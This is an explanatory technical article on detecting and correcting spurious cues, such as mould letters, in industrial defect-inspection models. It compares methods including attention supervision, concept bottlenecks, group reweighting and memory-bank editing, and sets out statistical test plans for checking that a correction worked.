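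The researchers also used two deliberately misleading targets in the corners of the image to test whether the physics mattered. They trained ten networks for each target and ten without guidance.

| Target | Validation loss | Valid outputs on the least similar specimens | Deletion test, before and after guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stress area with a sharp edge | 0.67 | 94% | 0.51 → 0.36 |
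| High-stress area that fades outwards | 0.67 | 67% | 0.47 → 0.31 |
| Misleading: square in one corner | 0.70 | 78% | 0.47 → 0.59 |
| Misleading: two corners, fading | 0.72 | 85% | 0.52 → 0.55 |
| None | 0.72 | 86% | 0.60 → 0.60 |

Lower values are better for both the validation loss and the deletion test, which removes the areas that the heatmap emphasises and measures how well the output survives. An output counts as valid if the network marks exactly one connected area, even if it is in the wrong place, so the middle column is only a rough sign of how well the networks work on new specimens.

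The sharp-edged stress target gave the best results, but the fading version, based on the same physics, did worse on the unfamiliar specimens than no guidance. Its results also varied widely between networks, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. Correct domain knowledge can therefore fail to help if its form does not suit the network.

The misleading targets are the closest this research comes to a mistaken expert. They did not make the validation loss worse than without guidance, possibly because they drew the networks away from the noisy crack path, so a team that checked only validation results would have missed the bad advice. The deletion test revealed it, because the heatmaps became less faithful to the networks' decisions under both misleading targets and more faithful under both physical ones.

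Talies and colleagues found that λ worked between about 0.5 and 3. Large values damaged the predictions within a few passes, and the networks rarely recovered. They also acknowledge that suitable domain knowledge is scarce. For example, foundry engineers know that pores tend to form in the thick sections of a casting, but a network trained to concentrate there might miss a crack in a thin section.

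Where no formula exists, the target can come from outlines of known defects. *Spatial Attention Supervision for Defect Localization* (Rezvani Boroujeni, Saraf and colleagues, 2026) uses the outlines that MVTec AD supplies for its 63 images of defective bottles. The loss is lower when the average activity of the network's last convolutional layer is concentrated on the defect, and higher when activity is strong on good bottles. Images without an outline, including 60 generated images of defective bottles, count only towards the classification part of the loss. A factory could therefore outline some of its defects and still train on the rest.

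The guided networks' activity maps matched the defects better in four of eight comparisons. In one network, EfficientNetB0, the probability that a defect pixel ranked above a normal one rose from 0.53 to 0.63. PatchCore, which was trained without outlines, scored 0.98 on the same measure. Classification did not change significantly in any of the guided networks, and Grad-CAM heatmaps improved significantly in only one of the four designs, so training mostly changed the map it was optimising.

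One design, ConvNeXt-T, did not respond to the guidance. Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues suggest that averaging the activity of its last layer gives a nearly flat map, so the loss has little to correct. The bottles also had no known spurious cue, and each run had only 9 to 12 defective images with outlines for checking the maps. The study therefore provides evidence about where networks respond, but little about whether outlines can remove a bias.

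Some methods called "knowledge-guided" involve no expert. In *Network Knowledge Prior Guided Learning for Data-Efficient Surface Defect Detection*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) train one network, turn its heatmaps into rough outlines and use those to guide a second. Because the outlines contain errors, their influence is greatest at the start of training and fades out by the end. On KolektorSDD, a set of 399 images of electrical parts, the second network reached an average precision (a summary of precision over all thresholds) of 100% without hand-drawn outlines.

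That result shows that the guidance can help when defective images are few. It doesn't show that the method removes shortcuts, which Dong and colleagues mention as a danger of small datasets. If the first network had relied on a mould letter, its heatmaps would mark the letter, and the second network would learn to focus on it. An expert could remove those areas from the heatmaps between the two stages, but this would add back some of the labour that the method was meant to save.

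### Correcting a model through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model is designed to make its reasoning easier to edit. The network first turns the image into values for named concepts, such as "pinholes" or "scratch", and a simple final layer then calculates the decision from those values alone. An expert can correct a wrong value for the part under inspection and get a new decision immediately, without retraining.

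In *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models*, Stropeni, Zaccaria and colleagues (2025) built a concept bottleneck model for industrial images. A vision-language model proposed the concepts and labelled the images with them, matching human labels 91.3% of the time on a sample of 400. In one test, the researchers trained the model on good parts and artificially generated defects, then corrected its concept values on real defects. Detection improved as they corrected more concepts, and it was close to perfect in most MVTec AD categories once the majority of concepts were correct.

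Results for transistors and toothbrushes got worse instead. Those categories had few concepts, and Stropeni and colleagues suggest that forcing each concept's value to a firm yes or no constrained the decision too much. The corrections in this test matched the dataset's labels, but an inspector's corrections might not. Before any correction, the model's AUROC was 81%, compared with 86% for a version of PatchCore built on the same small network, so making the concepts editable somewhat reduced detection performance.

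Correcting values cannot remove a bias in the final layer. Suppose a casting model calculates

score = 2 × pinholes + 4 × letter B − 3,

where each concept is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and rejects a casting with a positive score. A defective casting from mould A scores 2 − 3 = −1 and passes. Both of its concept values are correct, so an inspector would find nothing to change. The error lies in the weight on the letter. Setting that weight to zero is not enough either, because the highest possible score is then −1 and the model passes every casting. The final layer has to be fitted again without the letter, for instance as 2 × pinholes − 1.

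A concept can itself depend on a spurious cue. In the foundry's images, pinholes always appeared on castings with the letters of mould B, so the part of the network that detects pinholes could have learned to respond partly to the letters. Deleting the letter concept would not change that response. Enouen and Galhotra (2025) argue in *Debugging Concept Bottlenecks Through Intervention* that removal is insufficient when concepts are entangled or incomplete. In their method, CBDebug, an expert removes the spurious concepts, then the network is retrained on data rebalanced to break the link between those concepts and the label. They report that CBDebug clearly outperformed earlier concept-based methods when the mix of subgroups changed.

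Rebalancing needs at least a few exceptions, so the foundry would first have had to photograph good castings from mould B or defective ones from mould A.

Expert review is most needed when the software discovers its own concepts. This saves the work of labelling them, but *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) warns that such models are prone to learning concepts that a domain expert would consider spurious or irrelevant.

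People may also fail to make the corrections that these models allow. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) measured how often participants changed a concept value. The odds of a change were about five times higher when the model had detected the concepts wrongly than when it was right, so participants could tell the difference to some extent. But the fitted odds imply that a typical participant changed a value in only about 12% of the trials with wrong concepts, or about 35% when participants who never changed any are excluded.

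Asking experts for fewer corrections might help. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a model that learns which concepts to predict itself and which to defer to a person, allowing for human error. For one bird photograph, it deferred five of 112 concepts, including parts hidden by grass. Some of the answers may have been wrong, but together they corrected the model's identification of the bird. An inspection system could similarly refer a doubtful pore to an expert and classify the obvious ones itself. It might not refer the mould letter, because a model can read the letter with complete confidence even when it shouldn't use it to judge defects.

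## What other ways are there to correct the model?

Penalising a network for using the mould letter leaves the training images unchanged, so the letter still predicts the label perfectly. A foundry can instead change the images or how much each one counts in training. With some detectors, an engineer can also edit the stored examples without retraining.

### Repairing the data

The foundry's collection lacked good castings from mould B and defective castings from mould A. If mould B is still in use, its good castings are quick to photograph. Defective castings from mould A take much longer to collect. If 1% of that mould's castings are defective, inspectors have to examine about 3,000 to find 30.

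Adding only the easy group, good castings from mould B, may fix only half the problem. A network could then learn to reject only castings that have pinholes and come from mould B. That rule fits every image in the enlarged collection, but it passes every defective casting from mould A. The network might instead learn the simpler rule of looking for pinholes, but it can fit the data without doing so. Adding this group therefore removes the false rejects that staff would notice, but may leave missed defects, which would go unnoticed.

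Masking the cue needs no new castings. If the camera is fixed, the software can cover the same rectangle in every training and production image. Because both classes get the mask, it cannot become a new cue. However, the foundry's moulds also differed slightly in shape, and a mask over the letters would leave that difference visible. The mask would also hide any defect underneath, so someone would have to inspect that area separately.

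The foundry could also paste the cue onto images of both classes. Putting mould A's letters on images of half of its 141 defective castings and mould B's letters on images of half of its 139 good ones would give about 70 images in each of the four groups. Editing leaves traces, so the software should paste letters onto every image, including those that keep their original mould's letters. The method also works for pen marks, which the foundry could add to images of good castings. Pasting needs no more defects than the foundry already has, but like masking, it leaves the difference in shape.

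If a model is trained on outlines of objects, improving those outlines can also help correct it. In *XAI-Enhanced Semantic Segmentation Models for Visual Quality Inspection*, Clement, Nguyen and colleagues trained a network to outline cables and towers in 1,242 photographs of power lines. An expert studied its heatmaps and saw that it struggled when the background contained objects that looked like cables. The expert recommended drawing wider outlines around thin cables and giving confusing objects, such as white road markings, their own labels.

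After retraining, the network's overlap with the true cable outlines (the shared area divided by the combined area) rose from 55.1% to 58.1%. The overlap for the three types of tower changed by 0.03 points or less. Clement and colleagues did not compare these results with those from an expert who improved the outlines without heatmaps, so it is uncertain how much the heatmaps contributed.

*XEdgeAI* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Cao, 2024) describes a web page built for this kind of review, which shows the image, the model's outline, a heatmap and a written explanation. Experts look for problems in the validation images and then correct the training outlines. The old and new models are compared on the same validation images, which could make the improvement look larger than it would be on new images.

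A foundry could do the equivalent by outlining mould letters as a separate category, so that the network learns to distinguish them from flaws. This requires a model that trains on outlines, but the foundry's classifier had only one label per image.

### Balancing the groups

If the collection has a few exceptions to the spurious link, training can give them more influence. Suppose 800 training images contain 392 good castings from mould A, 392 defective ones from mould B, 8 defective ones from mould A and 8 good ones from mould B. Subsampling discards images until all four groups are the same size, which breaks the link completely but leaves only 32 images.

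Deep feature reweighting (DFR) uses such a balanced set more efficiently by retraining only the last layer of the trained network. The assumption is that the earlier layers already detect pinholes and the last layer just gives the letters too much weight.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) keeps all 800 images. It calculates the average loss in each group and gives more weight to groups where the loss has been high. It also adds C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of images in the group and C is a constant set by the user, so the amount added for a group of 8 is seven times that for a group of 392.

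"Just Train Twice" first trains a weaker network, then trains a second one that gives more weight to the images the first misclassified. The method would have no images to give more weight to if the first network classified all of the foundry's original 280 images correctly. It could also give more weight to mislabelled castings, because a network's predictions tend to disagree with incorrect labels.

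Delzer and Bender describe all of these methods except plain subsampling. In April 2026 they published tests of DFR, Group DRO and three corrections based on explanations. Two of the three, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, start by finding the direction inside the network that corresponds to the cue, much as TCAV does. P-ClArC then replaces an image's position along that direction with the average for images without the cue:

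a′ = a − vvᵀ(a − z).

Here a is the list of numbers the network computes internally for an image, v is the cue's direction (with length 1), and z is the average of these lists over images without the cue. If v = (1, 0), a = (3, 4) and z = (1, 2), the correction changes a to (1, 4). The second number, which could represent pinholes, stays the same. RR-ClArC instead retrains the network with a penalty for sensitivity to changes along v.

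The third, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), generates new training images. An image generator makes a small, realistic change that reverses the classifier's decision, and an expert judges whether the true class has changed. If the classifier accepts a previously rejected casting because the generator altered the letters but left the pinholes, the expert labels the altered image "defective". Adding it to the training set with that label helps to fill the missing group.

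| Method | Labels needed besides "good" and "defective" |
|---|---|
| Subsampling | The mould for every image |
| DFR | The mould for a smaller set covering all four groups |
| Group DRO | The mould for every training and validation image, with all four groups present |
| Just Train Twice | None for training |
| P-ClArC and RR-ClArC | The mould for a representative set, including at least one class with castings from both moulds |
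| CFKD | None, but an expert's verdict on every generated image |

Recording the mould is easy when its letters are visible in the picture, but a subtle change of focus between photography sessions would be much harder to label. Of the methods tested, only CFKD can be used when two of the groups are empty, as in the foundry's original collection.

### Which methods work when exceptions are scarce?

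Delzer and Bender tested the methods on photographs of faces, two kinds of medical image and artificial pictures of squares. The cues included a watermark, a person's gender, the background brightness and the colouring typical of one hospital's tissue slides. Four of the five collections came in two versions, which made nine datasets. The smallest group had only 8 training images and 2 validation images in every dataset except a collection of ovarian follicles, where the cue, the follicle's size, occurred naturally.

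The table averages the test results over the nine datasets, using correct group labels for the methods that need them.

| Method | Mean accuracy over the four groups | Accuracy on the worst group | Datasets where it came first | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% | – | – |
| DFR | 68.8% | 35.8% | 1 | Mean accuracy fell from 59.4% to 58.2% on one face dataset |
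| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% | 0 | Worst-group accuracy fell from 7.3% to 4.8% on another |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% | 0 | Worst-group accuracy rose only from 38.2% to 38.8% where gender was the cue |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% | 2 | Mean accuracy fell from 75.4% to 75.1% on one tissue dataset |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% | 6 | Worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2% on the same tissue dataset |

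The methods based on explanations ranked higher, but the test conditions put DFR and Group DRO at a disadvantage. DFR normally retrains the last layer on images not used to train the network. Delzer and Bender reused training images so that every method had the same data, but the networks had already memorised most of them. The error was therefore almost zero, which left little for the last layer to learn from. On the follicles, where DFR had 93 images per group and the network still misclassified some of them, mean accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.7%. Researchers usually apply Group DRO from the start of training, but here it had to start from a trained network.

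CFKD's lead also depended on an unusually good "expert": a second network, trained on data without the spurious link, judged the generated images. A foundry that had such data could use it to train its inspection model directly. A human expert would have to judge four generated images for every original, or 1,120 for the foundry's 280, which would take about three hours at ten seconds each. Bender is also the lead author of the paper that introduced CFKD.

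Delzer and Bender could not determine why CFKD failed on the tissue images, because they lacked the medical knowledge to judge the generated pictures. A foundry engineer would be better able to recognise an unrealistic image of a casting.

The lack of exceptions also made it difficult to choose among corrected models. If a group has only two validation images, accuracy on it can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so a model can look perfect by luck. This becomes more likely as a team tries more settings. For P-ClArC on one of the face datasets, validation accuracy was highest when the correction came after the network's first layer, but test accuracy was highest when it came after the sixth.

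The researchers also tried to get the group labels automatically with SpRAy, which groups similar heatmaps. The labels were good enough to use for only five of the nine datasets. In one of those five, SpRAy put 30 images in a group that should have contained 10, and only 20% of them had the right label. With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC's mean accuracy on the follicles was 68.8%, lower than with no correction.

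None of the images showed factory parts. Each result started from a single trained network, so small differences in the ranking mean little. Even with the best method, the networks misclassified more than a third of the worst group on average.

### Training that separates the defect from the background

Causal training tries to make a network respond to the defect itself and not to whatever usually appears with it. In causal inference, a standard way to remove the influence of a background b is to average over all backgrounds according to how common they are:

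P(y | do(d)) = Σ_b P(y | d, b) P(b).

Here d stands for the defect features, y is the label, and "do" means setting the defect features independently of the background. If the two moulds are equally common, the probability that a casting with pinholes is defective is the average of the probabilities for mould A and mould B. In the foundry's images, every casting with pinholes came from mould B and was defective. The probability for mould A therefore can't be estimated without new images or an assumption.

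In *Causal deep learning for explainable vision-based quality inspection under visual interference*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied causal training to fabrics, whose complex patterns can obscure defects. They trained a network with two sub-networks and used the difference between the sub-networks' features to separate defects from the background. The network reached 94.09% and 93.95% accuracy on two fabric datasets, better than the models they compared it with, and its Grad-CAM heatmaps focused on the defects.

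These results suggest that the method can cope with distracting patterns. A test of spurious cues would also need images that reverse the usual link between background and label. The foundry's problem is harder in one respect, because the mould letter is part of the casting and could look more like a defect than a fabric's pattern does.

### Correcting a detector without retraining

PatchCore represents good parts with entries in a memory bank, so an engineer can change the detector by adding or removing entries. Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari (2026) tested this in *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction*, using a version of PatchCore that divides each image into 784 patches and scores each one by its average distance to the nine nearest entries.

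When an engineer marks a false alarm as "normal", the program adds only those patches p that are unfamiliar:

minₘ ‖p − m‖ > τ,

where m runs over the entries already in the bank. The limit τ is the median distance between the original bank and the patches of good parts set aside for review. If the engineer marks a missed part as "defect", the program finds the part's most isolated patch and deletes the five entries nearest to it.

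In the earlier two-mould example, marking one good casting from mould B as normal would add the patches with its letters to the bank. Good castings from mould B would then score about 2 and defective ones about 5, so a threshold of 4 would classify both correctly.

Abbas and colleagues started with banks built from ten good images and simulated an engineer who was always right. They measured AUROC only on images the engineer never reviewed, because a corrected part is compared with copies of its own patches and so looks artificially normal. The table shows six of the 15 MVTec AD categories.

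| AUROC (%) | Ten good images | After corrections | Fully trained bank | Errors reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal nut | 67.7 | 92.7 | 90.0 | 42 |
| Toothbrush | 73.2 | 90.4 | 82.6 | 12 |
| Zipper | 75.0 | 86.4 | 87.7 | 44 |
| Pill | 57.9 | 79.1 | 92.8 | 77 |
| Screw | 46.7 | 67.1 | 87.0 | 90 |
| Capsule | 56.0 | 69.9 | 94.0 | 80 |

Corrections significantly improved 12 of the 15 categories and significantly harmed none. In the 11 categories with a sizeable gap between the small bank and the fully trained one, corrections closed a median of 66% of that gap. Ten samples plus corrections clearly outperformed hundreds without them only for metal nuts and toothbrushes, although the paper presents this as a general result.

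The review counts include only parts that the detector got wrong. On a production line, the engineer would also have to look at the correctly rejected parts to find the false alarms among them. In many factories, somebody already checks the rejects, so this may add little work.

Corrections also helped some fully trained banks. AUROC rose by 5 to 10 points for toothbrushes, metal nuts, zippers and screws, fell by 3 points for wire grids and did not change significantly in the other ten categories. When the program added every patch instead of only the unfamiliar ones, performance fell significantly in four categories.

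Correcting missed defects did not work. For toothbrushes, the only category in which the researchers tested deletions separately, deleting an average of 8.8 entries from the bank lowered AUROC by 1.3 points. A missed defect gets a low score because it resembles something normal, so deleting the nearest entries also makes good parts look unusual. When the researchers aimed the deletions at the patch that determined the score, AUROC fell from 81% to about 55%. Adding a second bank of known defects did not help either, and lowered AUROC by 30 points for screws.

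Adding entries can therefore lower a part's score but never raise it. Detection improves because the scores of good parts fall more than those of defective ones, and the program then lowers the threshold. An engineer who finds a missed defect has no comparable way to teach the detector about it.

### What happens after a wrong "normal" label

Because the simulated engineer made no mistakes, these results are an upper limit. Real inspectors miss many defects. If an engineer wrongly accepts 10% of the defective parts under review, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the first ten is labeled "normal".

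One such label could have a large effect. Suppose a pinhole is 5 away from each of its nine nearest entries in the bank, and the threshold is 4. If two patches from an identical pinhole are added, the average distance falls to (7 × 5 + 2 × 0)/9, or about 3.9, and the detector passes the part. An image has up to 784 patches, while a bank built from ten images had only 78 entries. The rule that admits only unfamiliar patches does not prevent this, because the patches showing the defect are likely to be the least familiar ones in the image.

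Kalantary and Khoramdel (2026), in *When More References Hurt*, measured the effect of such contamination on a similar detector for steel strip. They replaced 256 of the bank's 51,200 entries (0.5%) with patches showing defects. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all thresholds, fell from 0.103 to 0.076. Replacing 20% lowered it to 0.059. The detector was weak even with a clean bank, so the size of the drop may differ for a better detector.

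They also tested a filter for unchecked images. It compared each new patch with two trusted images and discarded the 20% that were least similar, whereas the rule that Abbas and colleagues use keeps unfamiliar patches and discards familiar ones. The filter removed 78% of the defective patches, but 63% of the patches it discarded were normal. An unfamiliar patch may be one the detector needs to learn or one it should reject, and distance alone cannot show which. On steel images not used to design the filter, a bank of eight verified good images scored 0.141, compared with 0.106 for the filtered bank.

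*What Memory Composition Does Not Tell Us About Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that cleaning the memory bank improved results in all 12 matched comparisons, but that the cleanest bank did not perform best. Removing every suspicious patch is therefore not the best approach. Very strict filtering may also discard rare but normal features.

Correctly labelling a harmless mark as normal could still make defects harder to find if the mark resembles a defect. Mao, Fulir and colleagues (2025) note in *Sequential PatchCore* that a water stain on metal can look like a dent, and they found that such impurities lowered their detector's performance. If an engineer marks a stained plate as normal, the stain's patches enter the bank, and a similar dent may then get a low score.

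A factory can limit the damage from a mislabelled part by recording which image each entry came from and who approved it, then deleting that part's entries. If the program thins out old entries to save space, the factory also needs saved copies of the bank. Abbas and colleagues suggest measuring how often engineers make mistakes before using the method with small banks. They also suggest letting engineers refer a doubtful part without changing the detector.

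### Rules that an inspector can correct

The 2022 system for inspecting castings from Müller and colleagues suggests whether flaws are tolerable, and lets users correct its reasons as well as its decisions. A neural network first outlines the flaws. The researchers trained it on whole-image labels and 86 hand-drawn outlines, after finding that heatmaps from ordinary classifiers did not reliably show where the flaws were.

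The program then measures each flaw's size, distance from the centre of the casting and elongation. Elongation is √(1 − b²/a²), where a is the flaw's length and b its width, so it is 0 for a round pore and 0.995 for a scratch ten times as long as it is wide. The program converts these measurements into categories, such as "large", "outer rim" and "very elongated". Rule-learning software called Aleph looks for combinations of these categories that separate defective castings from tolerable ones. The user sees the rule in words next to the image, for example "defective if there is a large flaw at the outer rim".

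The user can reject the decision, which adds the casting to the training examples with the opposite label. The user can also accept that a casting is defective but reject the reason. The program then generates an example that matches the rejected reason and labels it tolerable, which makes Aleph less likely to use that rule. Relearning takes less than ten seconds. But the researchers set Aleph to allow each rule up to ten counterexamples, so one rejection may not be enough to remove a bad rule.

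If the system gives a wrong reason for calling a casting tolerable, this trick does not work and the rules need more examples.

The rules use only measurements of outlined flaws, so the mould letter can't enter them directly. The network could still outline a letter by mistake. The user would see this in the picture, but correcting the rule would not retrain the network. A flaw that the network fails to outline never reaches the rules.

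The learned rules were 98% accurate, but the evidence is weak because the researchers had labelled the 86 castings as tolerable or defective "more-or-less arbitrarily" and had not yet tested the system with users. The study shows that this kind of correction is technically possible, but not that it improves inspection.

### Choosing a correction

The best choice depends partly on the type of model, since only some detectors have a memory bank, and partly on which castings the foundry can obtain.

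| Correction | Expert labour | Data needed | How to undo it | How it could hide defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph missing groups | Little for good castings, possibly weeks of inspection for defective ones | New castings from each mould | Retrain without the new images | Defective castings from one mould may still be missing |
| Mask the cue | One outline per camera view | Existing images | Remove the mask and retrain | Defects under the mask are invisible |
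| Paste the cue onto both classes | Hours of image editing | Existing images | Retrain on the originals | Other differences between moulds remain, and pasted letters may cover defects |
| Improve outlines | Redrawing outlines image by image | Existing images and a model that uses outlines | Restore the old outlines and retrain | New outlines may leave out real flaws |
| Balance groups | Recording the mould of each image | Examples of all four groups, preferably dozens of each | Return to the saved model | A lucky validation result may conceal a biased model |
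| Generate images with CFKD | About 1,100 verdicts for 280 images | Existing images and an image generator | Return to the saved model | Wrong verdicts add wrong labels |
| Edit the memory bank | One verdict per reviewed part | About ten good parts to start | Delete the entries from that part | One wrong "normal" label may admit similar defects |
| Correct the rules | One verdict on each decision and reason | Labelled images and dozens of outlined flaws | Withdraw the feedback and relearn | The rules never receive flaws that the network fails to outline |

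The obvious first step for the foundry is to collect good castings from mould B, which are easy to obtain and help both kinds of model. They may be enough to correct the mould problem in an anomaly detector. A classifier may still miss defective castings from mould A, and tests with masked or pasted letters cannot establish how it would handle real defective castings from that mould. The first few of these would therefore be more useful for testing the corrected classifier than for training it.

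## How can one tell that a correction worked?

A corrected classifier can produce cleaner heatmaps and still pass the same defective castings. The foundry therefore has to test the classifier on castings that go against the old correlation between mould and defect, such as defective ones from mould A. The foundry also has to check that the correction has not made the classifier worse at finding real flaws.

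### Why a better heatmap is weak evidence

Several of the correction methods described earlier train a network to improve its own heatmap. Evaluating the result with the same heatmap method is circular, because training has already optimised the score being measured. CoRe's alignment gain has this weakness, since ECLAD both produced the masks for the penalty and measured its effect.

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared several heatmap methods on the same corrected networks. One test used small pictures of clothing with a misleading square in one corner. The researchers applied the penalty from Ross and colleagues, which uses input gradients, and measured how strongly each heatmap highlighted the square. One of the methods, LIME, hides parts of an image and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the network's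 output.

| Heatmap method | Activity on the square before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradients, also used in training | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 34.8% | 24.2% |
| LIME | 57.6% | 27.4% |

Of the three methods, only the one used in training gave a perfect result. Accuracy was more informative than any of them. On test images where the square gave no useful clue, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 89.4%, about the same as for a network trained without squares.

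In the same study, heatmaps improved without any visible change in performance. On photographs of skin lesions, some with coloured patches, a penalty based on Grad-CAM cut Grad-CAM's activity on the patches from 35.2% to 0.9%, while accuracy stayed at 88.4%. Friedrich and colleagues take the lower score as a sign that the correction was useful, but they don't report accuracy separately for lesions where the patch was misleading, so the network's decisions may not have improved. After another correction, the heatmaps highlighted the photographs' dark corners, a cue the researchers had not known about.

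A network can satisfy a heatmap penalty by changing only the part that the heatmap measures. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained text classifiers to focus the attention in their top layer on words that people had marked as relevant. Agreement with those words rose from 35.6 to 78.6 on a scale of 0 to 100. Scores on five other measures of the same networks changed by 5.5 points or less. A layer-by-layer check found an effect only in the top layer, so the networks could still use the other words in lower layers.

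In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested image classifiers with three kinds of cue: a coloured square, a type of background and a tint over the whole image. Training that directly adjusted the heatmap raised the share of its activity on the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on images with randomly assigned cues by at most 1.6 points. Training on images that showed only the object raised this accuracy by up to 4.8 points, with the clearest gains for squares and backgrounds, which the researchers could cut out. They chose the strength of each correction by its accuracy on images with random cues, so even these gains may be overstated.

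Accuracy can improve after a correction even if the expert's advice was not responsible. When Friedrich and colleagues gave one correction method arbitrary masks on pictures of digits, accuracy rose by 17.8 points, compared with 18.2 points for correct masks. A foundry can check for this by training an extra network with randomly placed masks.

### Testing the decisions

The foundry's original test images still can't show whether a correction worked, and in other datasets a successful correction may even lower the score on the original images. Dembinsky and colleagues often saw accuracy fall on images where the cue still matched the class, because a network that stops using the cue misclassifies some images that the cue had made easy.

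Worst-group accuracy is a better guide than overall accuracy. Delzer and Bender's uncorrected tissue classifier was right on 99.0% of its validation images but only 9.2% of the test images in its worst group. After a correction, every group needs testing again, because a different group can become the worst. In one of their experiments, this happened to a group that the network had previously classified well.

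Castings from a third mould, C, would show how the classifier handles letters and shapes it has never seen. The foundry could run the same kind of test for a batch or camera by keeping all images from it out of training and correction. The gearbox study's test on unfamiliar categories of component is the closest factory example. Good results on mould C would not show that the correction worked for mould A, because the classifier might treat an unknown letter as neutral and still count the letter A as evidence of a good casting.

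To isolate the effect of the letters, the foundry can photograph each casting twice, once normally and once with a plain cover over the letters. The cover itself might affect the decision, so the foundry also needs to photograph some castings with the same cover over plain metal. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) describes a similar problem with plant photographs whose backgrounds had been masked out. Between 25% and 39% of the heatmap activity fell along the edge of the mask, which the model may have used as a shortcut. According to the paper, a lower score after masking could mean either that the mask removed a misleading cue or that it destroyed useful information.

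The foundry should compare recall before and after the correction for each type and size of defect, to check whether the correction has damaged real signals. It should measure recall separately for flaws close to the letters, since a penalty or mask there could have made the classifier less sensitive to them. In *Evaluating Generalization, Bias, and Fairness in Deep Learning*, Rattanaphan and Briassouli (2024) propose comparing recall across groups as a ratio. For example, recall of 76% for cracks and 95% for pinholes gives a ratio of 0.8.

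Such figures can mislead when images contain more than one type of defect, as was the case for 978 of the 3,243 labelled defects in their steel-sheet images. If a casting has both a crack and a pinhole, a whole-image classifier may reject it because of the crack and be counted as having found the pinhole. Results are clearer for castings with only one type of defect.

### A test plan for two moulds

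The following plan tests real castings from both moulds, with and without visible letters:

1. Collect 60 defective and 400 good castings from each mould. None of them may have played a part in training, correction or setting the threshold.
2. Have inspectors find and label the defects without seeing the classifier's output. If the defective castings came only from its reject bin, the ones it misses would be absent from the test.
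3. Record the type, size and position of every flaw, along with the batch and camera.
4. Photograph each casting with its letters visible and again with them covered.
5. Fix the threshold and the required result for each group before running the test.

The results below are invented to show how a good average can hide a failure. Each cell gives the number of correct decisions.

| Illustrative results | Letters visible | Letters covered |
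|---|---|---|
| Defective, mould A | **39 of 60 (65%)** | 58 of 60 (97%) |
| Defective, mould B | 59 of 60 (98%) | 58 of 60 (97%) |
| Good, mould A | 396 of 400 (99%) | 395 of 400 (99%) |
| Good, mould B | 394 of 400 (99%) | 395 of 400 (99%) |
| All castings | 888 of 920 (97%) | 906 of 920 (98%) |

With the letters visible, the classifier is right 97% of the time but misses 21 of the 60 defective castings from mould A. This could happen if a foundry's only correction was to add good castings from mould B to the training set.

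Images with the letters covered help to explain the failure. Suppose the classifier catches 20 of the 21 missed castings once their letters are covered, and misses one it had caught before. That would show that the flaws are visible in the images and that the classifier can detect them. If covering the letters had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 1 would happen by chance about once in 48,000 tests. The control pictures, with the cover over plain metal, would show whether the cover alone had caused the change.

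Even if the two columns had agreed, the foundry should still have tried swapping the letters, because swapping exposed the cue in the two-input example when covering them did not.

### How many defective parts are needed?

Suppose the classifier misses a share q of defective parts. The chance that it misses none of n independent parts is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives an upper limit with 95% confidence:

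q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

With 30 defective parts and no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as 9.5%. The same formula gives the 2.8% limit mentioned earlier for the 104 defective Bosch needles. The last column of the table assumes that 1% of castings are defective and that the foundry finds them by inspecting ordinary production.

| Miss rate to rule out | Defective parts needed, with no misses | Castings to inspect |
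|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | About 2,900 |
| 5% or more | 59 | About 5,900 |
| 1% or more | 299 | About 29,900 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | About 299,500 |

A single miss raises the number of parts needed to rule out a 10% miss rate from 29 to 46. With one miss in 30 parts, the upper limit on the miss rate is 14.9%.

These numbers apply to each group for which the foundry wants a guarantee. Thirty defective castings from mould B provide no evidence about mould A. If the foundry tests two types of defect from each of two moulds and wants 95% confidence that all four limits hold, it can replace 0.05 in the formula with 0.0125. Ruling out a 10% miss rate then takes 42 parts in each group, or 168 altogether.

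The parts must also be independent. Ten photographs of one cracked casting count as one part, and 60 castings from the same bad batch may provide little more evidence than a few independent ones. The limit holds only for conditions like those in the test, however large the sample. A trial of 2,995 defective castings under new lamps would not show how the system performs once the lamps have aged.

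Images used to correct the model cannot count towards these totals because the model may have memorised them. Abbas and colleagues scored separate images for this reason. Using a test set to choose between versions of the model causes a similar problem. If a team tried 20 versions that each miss 10% of defects, and their errors were independent, there would be a 58% chance that at least one version would find all 30 defects in a test set. Real versions would make many of the same errors, so the chance would be lower, but the chosen version would still need a test on new castings.

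### Relating detection to the size of the flaw

A single recall figure depends on how many large, easy flaws the test contains. Engineers in non-destructive testing, which looks for flaws without damaging the part, use a probability-of-detection curve instead. For each flaw they record its size a and whether the inspection found it. They then usually fit a curve of the form

log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁ log a,

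where p is the probability of detection. The fitting procedure chooses the values of β₀ and β₁ that make the recorded hits and misses most likely.

Engineers often summarise the probability-of-detection curve by a₉₀/₉₅, which *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning* (2019) describes as the smallest crack that an inspection finds 90% of the time, at 95% confidence. *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (2021) calls this target best practice but reports that the choice of 90 and 95 is arbitrary. A foundry would have to compare the resulting size with the largest flaw its specification allows.

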